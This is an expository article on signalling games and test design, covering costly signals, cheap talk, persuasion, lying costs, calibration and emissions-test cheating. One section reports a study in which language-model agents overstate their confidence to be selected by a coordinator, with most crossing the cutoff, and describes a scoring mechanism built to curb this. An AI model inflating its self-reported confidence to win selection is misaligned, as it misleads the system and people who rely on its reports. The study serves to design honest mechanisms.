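# Signalling games and fraud-proof information design: how senders game evaluations and how tests can resist it

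## The evaluation problem and the basic models behind it

Signalling games are models in which one party knows something that another needs to know before deciding, and acts partly to influence what the other will infer. Information design is the study of which signals a decision-maker should see, given that the choice of signals affects both her decisions and other people's incentives. Both apply when someone who wants an approval, a prize or a high rating controls part of the evidence for it. Carmakers in the United States, for example, do most of the emissions testing of their own cars, and banks report their holdings to supervisors before a stress test. The evidence may therefore overstate quality, and those who rely on it know this. Economists call a rule falsification-proof if nobody gains by falsifying under it, but the best rule may not always be falsification-proof.

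### A regulator and a product

Suppose a regulator must approve or reject a new car model. The manufacturer is the sender, and it wants approval whatever the car is like. The regulator is the receiver, who decides based on the evidence. The state of the world, s, is the margin by which the car beats the legal standard, and is negative if the car falls short. The regulator gains s by approving and 0 by rejecting, so she wants to approve exactly the cars with s ≥ 0. She cannot see s, so she relies on a test, which is a rule that takes a state as input and produces a signal, possibly at random. Statisticians call this a Blackwell experiment. A test might pass every car that meets the standard and fail the rest, or it might give some bad cars a one-in-five chance of passing. Whoever sets the test in advance is the designer.

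In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) apply this set-up to vehicle emissions, with the US Environmental Protection Agency as both designer and receiver. They show that their analysis is unchanged if two separate bodies with the same objective fill those roles.

With no evidence, the regulator approves everything if the average state μ is positive and rejects everything if it is negative. This gives her max{μ, 0}, which is the least she can get from any test. If s is spread evenly between −3 and 2, the average is −0.5, so she rejects every car and gets 0. If she could see s, she would approve the two-fifths of cars that comply, with an average margin of 1, and get 0.4 per car, which is the most she can get from any test.

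Four older models explain how some of this value might reach her. In none of them can the sender tamper with a measurement.

### Costly signals

An employer cannot observe an applicant's productivity but can observe their education. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when the employer could infer productivity from education, supposing that education adds nothing to productivity. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level k costs the less productive applicants k and the more productive k/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least k is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pays them those amounts.

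Under that wage schedule, every applicant chooses either 0 or k, because any other amount adds cost without raising the wage. A less productive applicant chooses 0 if 1 > 2 − k, that is, if k is above 1. A more productive one chooses k if 2 − k/2 > 1, that is, if k is below 2. So for any k between 1 and 2 the two groups separate, and the employer finds that the people he hires are as productive as he expected.

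The cost of education has to fall with quality because the reward does not depend on quality. Both kinds of applicant would get the same raise of 1, so if they also faced the same cost, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Spence treats a cost that falls with quality as necessary but not sufficient. If education came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would not keep out the less productive applicants, and three would cost the more productive applicants more than the raise.

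Even when education is less costly for the more productive applicants, it can fail to reveal who they are. Suppose half the applicants are of each kind and the employer pays the average productivity, 1.5, to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education, and 1 to anyone with less. Everyone then gets 0.4 units, because anyone who got less would be worse off, and the employer cannot tell the two kinds apart. Separation, in turn, leaves both groups worse off than they would be with no signalling. Without signalling, everyone in the same population would earn 1.5. In every separating equilibrium with required education k, the less productive get 1 and the more productive keep 2 − k/2, which is less than 1.5.

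How large is the loss in general? Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, measure it as a share of what a sender would gain by proving its quality for free. When costs and rewards have constant elasticities, the share is

W = β / (β + σ),

where β is the percentage by which the reward rises when perceived quality rises by one per cent, and σ is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when true quality rises by one per cent. In the textbook case both equal 1, and senders burn half the surplus. Making the signal harder to produce does not help, at least where difficulty simply multiplies everyone's cost: people do less of the costly thing, but each unit costs more, and the share stays where it was.

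In Spence's model, applicants can get more education but cannot forge a diploma, and those who find education easier to get are the ones the employer wants. Neither condition has to hold when a score can be inflated. A firm with a mediocre product and clever engineers may have high gaming ability, meaning it can raise a measurement with little effort, so a high score could reflect either a good product or skill at gaming the test.

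### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an informed sender who can send any message at no cost to a receiver, who then acts. The two prefer somewhat different actions. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible states into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected the proof, but the theorem still holds.

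In a standard example, the state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to the state, the sender wants one that is higher by b, and each dislikes the squared distance from what they want. Exact reports cannot be an equilibrium, because a sender whom the receiver believed would add b to every number. Vaguer reports can still be informative. With b = 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reports only "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above it), and the receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. A sender below 0.3 prefers to report low, because reporting high would raise the action too far above what they want, and a sender above 0.3 prefers to report high. Each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it, so a smaller b allows finer reports (three intervals at b =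 0.05). Once b reaches 0.25, the sender's reports convey no information in equilibrium.

The regulator's case is worse than any of these because the manufacturer wants approval in every state, so the two do not share even a rough interest in accuracy. If some message led to approval more often than another, every manufacturer would send it. All messages in use must therefore lead to approval equally often, and the regulator again gets max{μ, 0}. One could say that cheap talk already contains the purest form of inflation, since senders can exaggerate freely and without limit, and the receiver discounts the exaggeration completely. But it includes no measurement, and no penalty or discomfort that might deter false claims.

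### Disclosure of claims that the receiver can verify

Some models let the sender withhold information but not lie. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. He may report or conceal any of them, but whatever he reports must be true, perhaps because a demonstration would expose a lie. Milgrom proved that the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase, including the bad news, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

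The usual explanation for why sellers disclose quality is unravelling. Suppose products come in grades 1 to 5, equally common, and buyers pay for the grade they expect. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect a 3, so sellers of 4s and 5s would show their certificates. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so sellers of 3s would show theirs too. That would leave only 1s and 2s undisclosed, so sellers of 2s would also disclose. Only sellers of 1s would have no reason to, so buyers would be right to assume that a silent seller has the worst grade.

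In Milgrom's proof, a salesman can always hand over all his data, so in equilibrium no buyer thinks less of a product than the full data would warrant. A rational buyer's estimates are also correct on average, so if she never underestimates, she can never overestimate either. Her estimate is therefore the one that the full data would have given her.

Milgrom points out that the argument requires more than truthful documents, because the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also analysed a variant in which she can take in only k of a larger number of results. The salesman then reports the k most favourable, and she assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one he showed her.

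Scepticism of this sort counters concealment but doesn't correct a number that was wrong before anyone disclosed it. If a manufacturer can doctor the car on the test bench, it will gladly show the regulator an authentic certificate with an inflated figure.

### Persuasion by a committed test

In the fourth model, the sender also designs the test. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) let the sender choose any test, provided that the receiver knows which test it is and sees the true result. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to put before a judge. The numbers in that example apply unchanged to the regulator.

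Say a car is either safe or unsafe, the regulator's prior belief that it is safe is 0.3, and she approves if her belief is at least 0.5. With no test she never approves. With a perfectly accurate test she approves 30 per cent of the time. The manufacturer's best choice is a test that passes every safe car and also passes an unsafe car with probability 3/7. The chance of a pass is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

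and the chance that a car which has passed is safe is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, just enough for approval. The regulator knows that 70 per cent of cars are unsafe, knows that the manufacturer chose the test to win her over, and approves 60 per cent of them.

The regulator reasons correctly. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs after the test average to her prior belief of 0.3 that the car is safe. If she approves with probability p, and only when her belief is at least 0.5, then 0.5p can be at most 0.3, so p can be at most 0.6. For any prior μ below one half, the same reasoning gives a maximum approval probability of 2μ. The manufacturer's best test reaches this limit. A fail proves the car unsafe, because failing safe cars would only reduce approvals. A pass leaves the regulator indifferent between approving and rejecting, because if she strictly preferred to approve, the manufacturer could pass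 more unsafe cars and still have them approved. The test does not benefit the regulator, who decides correctly 70 per cent of the time with it and would do the same by rejecting every car.

The model depends on commitment, the power to fix a rule in advance and keep to it even when another decision would later look better. A manufacturer holding a failed result, for example, would like to report a pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that outside constraints often prevent this, such as the requirement by journals and the US Food and Drug Administration that researchers register the design of a drug trial beforehand. They also show that the outcomes are the same under a weaker assumption, where the sender can hide results but can send only verifiable messages, and the receiver knows which test it ran. They further show that no other communication game between the two parties would give the sender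 more than commitment does.

Frechette (2017), in slides for a laboratory experiment, sorts three of these models by commitment and verifiability. Cheap talk has neither, disclosure has only verifiability, and Bayesian persuasion has only commitment. In the experiment, the sender picks a reporting rule, learns the colour of a ball, and may then secretly revise the rule. The original rule determines the message with probability ρ, so ρ measures how much commitment the sender has.

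Receivers can also gain from commitment, sometimes by committing to see less of what the sender does. In *Bayesian Elicitation*, Whitmeyer (2020) describes a chief operations officer deciding whether to close a branch that is viable with probability 2/3. The branch manager knows whether it is viable and must decide whether to buy new equipment. He gains 1 from making the investment choice that suits the branch and 2 if it stays open. If the officer sees his choice, the manager of an unviable branch will invest to make it look viable. She then learns nothing, keeps the branch open, and is right two-thirds of the time. If an intermediary reports to her instead, it can raise an alarm half the time when the manager does not invest and never when he does. She closes the branch only after an alarm. The manager of an unviable branch now gets 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 from not investing, the same as from investing,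 so he is willing not to invest. The officer is then right 5/6 of the time. Whitmeyer proves that when the receiver has only two actions and cares about the sender's message only for what it reveals, choosing how much to see serves her as well as committing to a decision rule.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot distort a result and that the item tested is genuine. If the manufacturer can secretly substitute a safe prototype for an unsafe car at no cost, every car passes. A pass then leaves the regulator's belief that the car is safe at 0.3, and she rejects them all. The probability of approval falls from 0.6 to zero, so the manufacturer would be better off if it could not cheat. The test works only if falsifying it costs at least 4/7 of the value of approval, because a swap raises an unsafe car's chance of passing by 4/7.

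### When falsification is free and unseen

A cleverer test might do better. The usual tool for searching over all possible rules is the revelation principle. Under this principle, a designer who can reach an outcome in equilibrium with some rule can also reach it with a rule under which the sender reports the truth and the receiver follows a recommendation. She can build the sender's misreporting and the receiver's conclusions into the rule itself, so neither gains by departing from it. The truth-telling half of the principle holds when falsification is free but fails when it is costly, because building a falsification into the rule also removes the cost that held other senders back.

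Perez-Richet and Skreta use it to show that no test helps the regulator in that case. Any test, however many grades and however much randomness it uses, combines with the regulator's response to the grades to give each possible input t a probability of approval, A(t). The regulator does not see the falsification, so A(t) cannot depend on whether t is the true state. Every manufacturer can feed in any t at no cost, so each picks one with the highest A(t), whatever its true state. All states therefore have the same chance of approval, and the regulator's payoff is max{μ, 0}, the same as with no test. In the example with states between −3 and 2, she loses the full 0.4.

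A higher pass mark or a finer scale does not change this. The designer needs falsification either to have a downside for the sender or to be visible to the receiver.

### Four points of attack

A sender can interfere with evidence at several points, and the remedies differ. It can inflate the claim, as when a car manufacturer states a better emissions figure in its application than it knows to be true. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a case between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can lie but lying lowers its payoff. The sender can also falsify the input to the test, as when engine software detects a test and reduces emissions until it ends. The laboratory then measures the emissions correctly, but they differ from what the car emits on the road.

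The manufacturer can also choose which results to show. Even if every measurement is sound, it can run ten and submit the best three. Or it can pay or pressure the laboratory to write "pass" under a failing measurement. In the model that Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) analyse in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, an official report stands with some fixed probability, and otherwise the sender writes it. A manufacturer that tampers with the car still needs it to pass the test, so the designer can respond by changing how the test treats each input. If the manufacturer writes the report itself, the car doesn't need to pass.

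## Self-reported quality: inflated claims when lying has a cost

A professor writes a reference letter for a student the employer has never met. The letter contains no measurements, and the professor would like the student to get a somewhat better job than the student deserves. If exaggeration has no cost, the letter is cheap talk, and the employer can learn only roughly how good the student is. But exaggeration usually does have a cost, because an audit may expose a false figure, falsifying accounts takes a manager's time, and many people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses how such costs affect the claims people make.

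### How much to exaggerate

Let t be the student's true quality, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Let m be the quality that the letter claims, and a the level of job that the employer offers. She wants a to equal t. The referee's payoff is

−(a − t − b)² − k(m − t)²,

so he wants a job b above what the student merits, and a lie costs him k times the square of its size.

Suppose that better students get higher claims according to some rule m(t), and that the employer knows the rule and works back from each claim to the quality behind it. A referee can then pass off a student of quality t as one of quality t′ by writing m(t′), which gives him

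−(t′ − t − b)² − k(m(t′) − t)².

The rule can last only if t′ = t is his best choice. Setting the derivative with respect to t′ to zero at that point gives 2b − 2k(m(t) − t)m′(t) = 0, or

m′(t) = b / (k(m(t) − t)).

The rule starts at m(0) = 0, because a referee gains nothing by inflating a claim that will still mark the student as the worst. If v = m − t is the amount of inflation, the equation becomes v′ = (b/k − v)/v. Inflation therefore rises steeply at first and then levels off as it approaches b/k. The exact solution is

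v = (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b)).

When b = 0.1 and k = 1, a claim of 0.1 comes from a student of quality 0.037, a claim of 0.2 from one of 0.114, and a claim of 0.5 from one of 0.401. The inflation in that last claim is 0.099, close to its limit of 0.1. A claim of 1 would come from a student of quality 0.9, so better students have no higher claim to make.

Separation cannot continue past 0.9, and it stops a little earlier. If only students above 0.9 got the top claim, the employer would offer them 0.95, and referees of students just below 0.9 would make the top claim too. The cutoff is about 0.862, where a referee is indifferent between two claims. If he claims 0.962, the student gets a job of 0.862, and he loses 0.1² for the disappointing job and 0.1² for the lie, or 0.02 in total. If he claims 1, the student gets 0.931, the average for everyone with that claim, and he loses 0.031² for the job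 and 0.138² for the lie, again about 0.02. Every student above the cutoff gets a claim of 1 and a job of 0.931, including a perfect student, for whom the claim is true and the job is too low.

The ceiling causes this pooling. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) study the same problem without an upper limit on quality or claims, which might be reasonable for a share-price forecast. They find an equilibrium in which every claim reveals the truth, however small the cost of lying, because the sender always has room to inflate a little more.

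### Who pays for the inflation

Below the dividing line, the employer infers each student's quality exactly. The referees know this, but each would still do worse if he stopped exaggerating. If a referee truthfully wrote 0.4 for a student, the employer would infer a quality of 0.302. The referee would lose about 0.039, compared with 0.02 if he inflated like everyone else.

Each referee therefore bears a lying cost of about b²/k, here 0.01, to get the same job he would have got by proving the truth for free. A higher k reduces this waste. With k = 4, inflation falls to 0.025 and its cost to 0.0025. In Frankel and Kartik's result, by contrast, multiplying everyone's cost of signalling left the loss unchanged. The loss falls here because an honest claim already rises with quality and has no lying cost, so a referee only has to stay a fixed distance above it. That distance is inversely proportional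 to k, and the lying cost is k times the square of the distance, so the cost falls as k rises.

The employer loses only because she cannot tell the top students apart, and her average squared error is about 0.0002. With the same bias and no penalty for lying, it would be about 0.031 even in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. If she let the referee choose the job, it would be b², or 0.01. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that for k of at least 1/4 and b below 3/16, the receiver always does better by reading inflated claims than by delegating the decision. With no penalty for lying, delegating is better, at least whenever cheap talk could convey any information.

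Lying costs help less when the sender's bias is large. If b is at least k + 1/4, every sender makes the highest claim and the receiver learns nothing. A manufacturer that wants approval regardless of its car's quality is closer to this case than a fond professor. Letting the sender stay silent does not change the result, because the receiver can take silence as a sign of the worst quality. The outcome approaches the full disclosure that unravelling produces as k grows, while a strongly biased sender's claims become uninformative as k falls to zero.

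### Readers who believe what they read

So far the receiver has known the rule. Kartik and colleagues also consider an analyst who recommends a share to many investors, some of whom take the recommendation literally. Lying costs the analyst nothing, and he cares about the investors' average response, which he wants to be b above the truth. If a fraction α of investors are credulous, his equilibrium claim is

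m(t) = t + b/α.

With b = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the sender overstates his quality by 0.5. The credulous fifth of receivers respond 0.5 too high and the rest infer the truth, so the average response is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 too high, which equals b, the amount he wants.

Halving the number of credulous investors doubles the exaggeration, so each remaining one makes a larger error and the analyst does as well as before. Educating some investors therefore harms those who stay credulous, at least in a model where claims have no upper limit. The paper concludes that when every investor is sophisticated, a bank has reason to separate its research from its investment banking, because its bias only makes its advice less informative. But when some investors are credulous, the bank profits from deceiving them and may not separate the two unless the law requires it.

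The analyst gets his ideal outcome because he cares only about the average. If he faced a single investor who might be credulous, the risk that she would believe him and go further than he wants would restrain him, much as a lying cost would.

### Claims about odds

Many claims of quality are statements of probability. Redfin, an American property website, calls a house a "hot home" if it has at least a 70 per cent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. One hot home that fails to sell doesn't prove the label wrong, but the results for a large number of them can show whether it is accurate. Forecasters call a claim calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time.

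Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, let a sender apply labels that state odds, using a method the receiver cannot see. For each label, they measure the distance between the stated odds and the true odds among the items that carry it. The sender's payoff falls by λ times the average distance. This penalty might represent damage to a firm's reputation when outsiders check its record.

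A sender can avoid this cost without revealing everything, because a vague statement can be perfectly calibrated. In the reference-letter model, by contrast, only stating the student's exact quality avoids a cost. As the cost of lying becomes very large, the letters therefore approach full disclosure, while the labels approach what the sender would choose if it could commit to a test.

The car example from the previous section, in which the manufacturer could get 60 per cent of cars approved by committing to a test, shows when this happens. Suppose those cars carry a label reading "50 per cent likely to be safe", just enough for approval, and the regulator sees only the label. The manufacturer will be tempted to put the label on more unsafe cars. If it labels an extra share ε of all cars, all of them unsafe, the average distance rises by ε/2, which costs the manufacturer λε/2. If the regulator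 approves labelled cars with probability p, the manufacturer gains pε, taking the value of an approval as 1. It therefore refrains only if p is at most λ/2.

With λ = 1, the regulator can approve only half of the labelled cars, so total approvals are 30 per cent. She is willing to do this because she is indifferent between approving and rejecting them. Once λ reaches 2, she can approve all the labelled cars, and the manufacturer gets 60 per cent approved. A higher penalty for false claims makes the manufacturer better off because the regulator can trust its claims more.

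Guo and Shmaya also find that a sender with little to lose should use labels that describe very different groups. In their example, a product is worth −2, −1 or 1 to the buyer, with probabilities 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8. A sender who could commit would recommend all the 1s and an equal number of −1s, and sell three-quarters of its products. But half of the recommended group would then be −1s, so slipping in a few more would barely change its make-up. When λ is low, the sender does better to recommend the 1s, the −2s and only a quarter of the −1s. The recommended group then contains few −1s, and each extra one adds 4/5 to the miscalibration measure instead of 1/2. The sender gives up some sales to raise its own penalty for cheating. Guo and Shmaya see a similar logic in Airbnb's "superhost" badge, which requires hosts to cancel fewer than 1 per cent of bookings, so two cancellations in quick succession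 are enough to make customers suspicious.

Real labels are not always calibrated. In March 2018, Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 homes around Chicago that Redfin had labelled "hot" and found that 53.1 per cent had an accepted offer within two weeks. Their theory allows for miscalibrated labels. With λ = 1, the manufacturer could label the same 60 per cent of cars "certainly safe". The regulator, knowing that half of them are safe, would discount the label, as with an inflated reference letter, but still approve them all. The manufacturer's gain net of the cost would be 0.3, the same as with the honest label. The Redfin figures do not show whether house buyers discount the "hot" label in this way or believe it.

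A long record can replace an explicit cost of lying. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert who makes repeated forecasts to a decision-maker, who checks them against what happened. To pass the check, the expert can be less precise than her knowledge allows, but she can't misrepresent what she knows. Jain and Perchet show that a fully informed expert can still achieve the best outcome available to a sender with commitment, while an uninformed one can achieve only the worst.

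### Laboratory evidence

All of this assumes that lying has a cost. When no one can catch the liar, any cost must come from the liar's own reluctance to lie, which a simple experiment can measure. A subject rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives money in proportion to the report. The experimenter cannot tell who lied but knows how an honest group's reports would be distributed.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016, revised 2019) combined 90 studies of this type, with 44,390 subjects in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is the average payoff from honest reports and 1 is the payoff if everyone reports the best outcome, subjects averaged 0.234, so they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The most a subject could gain ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, and an extra dollar shifted the average by at most 0.005.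 In the die experiments, subjects reported the second-highest number more than one time in six, which shows that some people lied only partially.

Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 subjects to find out what kind of cost this was. In one, subjects drew from an urn, and the chance of the better-paid draw was either 10 or 60 per cent. The estimated share of subjects who falsely claimed the better-paid draw was almost 30 percentage points higher when the chance was 60 per cent. A cost that depends only on the claim and the truth, like k(m − t)², cannot explain this, because the lie was the same in both cases. Subjects also lied less when the experimenter could see what they had drawn. The explanations consistent with these results combine a dislike of lying with a dislike of looking like a liar. If so, k is not constant, and a glowing letter would be easier to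 write at a school with many excellent students, where it arouses less suspicion.

Companies may have no such scruples, so for them the cost of lying has to come from penalties or damage to their reputation. Guo and Shmaya cite field studies in which chain hotels and restaurants were less likely than independent ones to manipulate their online reviews.

Experiments with a receiver are harder to interpret. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model in the laboratory. Average payoffs were close to those in the most informative equilibrium, but senders revealed more than the theory allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same pattern among Taiwanese subjects.

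Either a cost of lying or limited reasoning would produce this result. Suppose some senders tell the truth, some receivers believe what they are told, and other senders exaggerate just enough to exploit those receivers. Messages then remain informative even though nobody minds lying. Cai and Wang explain their data with models of this kind. The die-rolling experiments are better evidence for a cost of lying, since their subjects had no opponent to misjudge.

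Laboratory experiments have also tested commitment, which Guo and Shmaya's cost of lying is meant to replace. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, vary the probability that a sender's original reporting rule will stand, as in the design described earlier, and whether messages are verifiable. In theory, commitment should let senders hide more when messages are verifiable, because without it they end up disclosing everything. If messages are unverifiable, senders have no credibility without commitment, so it should let them convey more.

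Subjects responded in both of the predicted directions, but some behaved as if they had overlooked their commitment. They revealed too much when information was verifiable and too little when it was not, so verifiability improved receivers' information more than the theory predicts. A designer who assumes, as the persuasion model does, that senders make full use of their commitment may therefore expect too much information from unverifiable claims.

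### Scoring reports when a place is at stake

If the receiver eventually learns the outcome, she can reward accuracy. Suppose the sender reports probability r that an event will happen, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if not. Under the Brier score, the reward is 1 − (r − y)². If the sender believes the probability is q, reporting r instead of q lowers the expected reward by (r − q)², so reporting q is best if the score is the only reward.

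*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of six language models that each find material to answer a query and state how confident they are that it is relevant. A coordinating program selects the two most confident models. Each model's instructions attach a reward to being selected, which gives it a reason to overstate its confidence.

Suppose a place among the chosen is worth 0.1 to an agent that believes its material is relevant with probability 0.50 but must report more than 0.53 to be chosen. Reporting 0.54 lowers its expected score by 0.04² = 0.0016 and gains it the 0.1. Multiplying the score by 10 or 50 would not deter it. Multiplying by 63 would, but an agent that needed to add only 0.01 would still cheat until the multiple reached 1,000. In general, with a prize g and a score weighted by η, an agent gains by exaggerating by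 d whenever g > ηd². For any finite η, some agents will be close enough to the cutoff to gain, because the penalty shrinks with d while the prize stays the same.

The referee's penalty also rose smoothly with the size of his lie, so a small lie brought almost no penalty. But unlike at a cutoff, where a tiny lie can win the whole prize, a slightly higher claim got his student only a slightly better job, so his inflation settled at a level that the employer could undo.

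Zhou and colleagues computed the most profitable report in 50 artificial cases near a cutoff. When selection was the only reward, that report crossed the cutoff in 100 per cent of the cases where crossing was possible. The figure was 28 per cent with a Brier score added and zero under Zhou and colleagues' own mechanism. They also asked language models to report their confidence. Of those below the cutoff, 95.8 per cent crossed it when selection was the only reward, and 51.6 per cent did so with the Brier score added.

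Audited pivot scoring keeps the Brier score but changes other parts of the reward. It subtracts the value of being selected, so agents gain nothing from selection itself. It checks a random sample of the material, including material from unselected agents, and scales up the payments for what it checks so that the average payment is the same as if it had checked everything. A selected agent earns credit if its material proves relevant but is charged the value that the others lose by its presence.

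Suppose there is one place, worth 1 if the material in it is relevant, and a rival honestly reports a 0.53 probability that its material is relevant. If an agent that believes its own probability is 0.50 overstates it and takes the place, it expects to earn 0.50 but is charged 0.53, the expected contribution of the rival it displaced. It expects to lose 0.03, plus a little from the Brier score. An agent that believed 0.56 could win the place with an honest report and would expect to gain 0.03. The charge makes each agent want the allocation that honest reports would produce, and the Brier score gives it a reason to report its exact belief.

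Most of the improvement comes from subtracting the prize. The authors compared their mechanism with an older one that subtracts the prize and pays the Brier score but has no charge. They gave the language models a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report and left the choice to them:

| Reward | Models that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Selection plus Brier score | 75.3% |
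| Prize subtracted, Brier score | 2.1% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.8% |

The older mechanism reproduced the honest selection for 92.5 per cent of queries, compared with 85.5 per cent for the newer one. The charge helps most when agents miscalculate. In simulations with random errors in the calculated payoffs, 11.2 per cent of reports changed the selection with the charge, compared with 18.6 per cent without it.

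The guarantee of honesty assumes that the platform knows exactly what selection is worth to each agent and can take that amount back. An employer reading reference letters can do neither, since the referee's reward is the student's job. Even a small mistake brings the cutoff problem back. When the platform misjudged the value of selection by 5 per cent, audited pivot scoring reproduced the honest selection only 46.5 per cent of the time, and the older mechanism did so about 15 per cent of the time. The proof also assumes that agents do not collude, care only about the current round and are indifferent to risk. Indifference to risk matters because rare audits require large payments. When the platform checked one item in ten, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full checking in the web-search task, and 30 times as high in a task on diagnosing database faults.

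## Emissions tests: falsified inputs that nobody sees

To sell a new car model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and its application must include laboratory results. The car runs on a dynamometer, a treadmill for vehicles, through a published series of speeds. In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for this market. According to the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, whose statement of facts Volkswagen accepted as true, supervisors realised that they could not build an engine that would both meet the stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough customers. Engineers then wrote software, known in US law as a defeat device, that recognised the published test. It kept the car within the limits during the test and cut back the emissions controls on the road.

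Leaving the controls on would have made the cars harder to sell. The larger engines cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution, and using enough of it on the road would have required a bigger tank, leaving less boot space. In the smaller engines, parts began to fail around 2012, and engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that every car started in road mode, and had it check the angle of the steering wheel, which stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance and told regulators that it was an improvement.

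The laboratory test never exposed the software. A team at West Virginia University did, by testing three cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and gave Californian regulators false explanations for more than a year. The regulators asked increasingly specific questions and ran their own tests, and US authorities threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee, against instructions, told the regulators that the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer than on the road. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars at about 590,000. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, in addition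 to about $11 billion for car owners and a fund to remedy the pollution.

A week after making the violation public, the EPA changed its testing. In a letter to manufacturers, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, Bunker (2015) warned that the agency might add driving cycles and conditions from normal use to the standard ones, and might ask for production vehicles. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported that the changes would include testing on the road. The regulations already allowed such tests, but manufacturers could now expect the EPA to run them. Software that recognises one published cycle is less useful when the next test may follow another.

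### The gap between test and road

A manufacturer can also game a test without a defeat device by modifying the car it submits. Under the European laboratory procedure in force until the late 2010s, it could leave out optional equipment, tape over the seams, take off the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres. The rules did not expressly forbid modified test cars, and the manufacturers paid the laboratories.

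Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' fuel use in the official test with their fuel use on the road. They used records from a Dutch fuel-card company, whose customers enter their odometer reading each time they fill up. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million transactions by 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. Cars released before the European Union regulated carbon emissions used 10 to 15 per cent more fuel on the road than in the test. The EU announced its standard in 2007, and the gap exceeded 45 per cent for cars released in 2014. About 65 per cent of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the policy began was false.

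Most of the drivers had company cars and may have driven them harder than other people drive theirs, but that would explain a rising gap only if the difference had grown. The rise also remains after controls for car model, season, distance driven and car age. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2019) found a growing gap in data on about 1.3 million vehicles from eight countries. The evidence that gaming caused the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists, because the standard applied to every manufacturer at once and left no unaffected group for comparison. Reynaert and Sallee call their evidence suggestive and say they can think of no other plausible explanation.

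The gap rose for all ten brands compared, and its spread across car types did not widen. A regulator who knew the average gap could therefore have corrected most ratings by allowing for it, as the employer does with inflated reference letters. ICCT's *Lab to road* (2017) recommended this correction for the fuel-consumption labels that buyers see.

Inflated ratings could benefit buyers overall. A strict standard makes cars more expensive or pushes buyers towards models they like less, and gaming lets manufacturers avoid part of the cost of complying and pass on some of the saving. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers' gain from this was typically about ten times what they lost by choosing cars on false figures. When there was no standard to evade, gaming harmed buyers by raising the prices of cars that were no better. Reynaert and Sallee valued the environmental loss, the difference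 between apparent and actual emissions reductions, at $1.2 billion a year for Europe from 2010 to 2014.

### A model of covert falsification

Under covert falsification, a regulator expects manufacturers to falsify the input to a test but cannot see them do it. Perez-Richet and Skreta solve for the best test in this case.

As before, the regulator gains s, a car's margin over the legal standard, by approving it. The margin lies between a negative worst value, s_min, and a positive best value, s_max. The manufacturer gains 1 from approval in every state, and can make a car in state s look like one in state t at a cost of

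γc(t|s),

where c gives the pattern of costs and γ their overall size. An honest input costs nothing, and the cost rises with the distance between s and t. It may consist of engineering work, lost performance, or the fine that the manufacturer expects to pay if someone finds out. The regulator knows γ and c, and commits to a test before the manufacturer acts.

The result depends on two further assumptions. The upward triangular inequality says that for any states s ≤ m ≤ t,

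c(t|m) + c(m|s) ≥ c(t|s).

One large falsification, in other words, costs no more than two smaller ones that cover the same ground. This holds when each extra bit of exaggeration is cheaper than the last. The costlier-to-top property says that

c(s_max|0) ≥ min{c(s_min|0), 1}.

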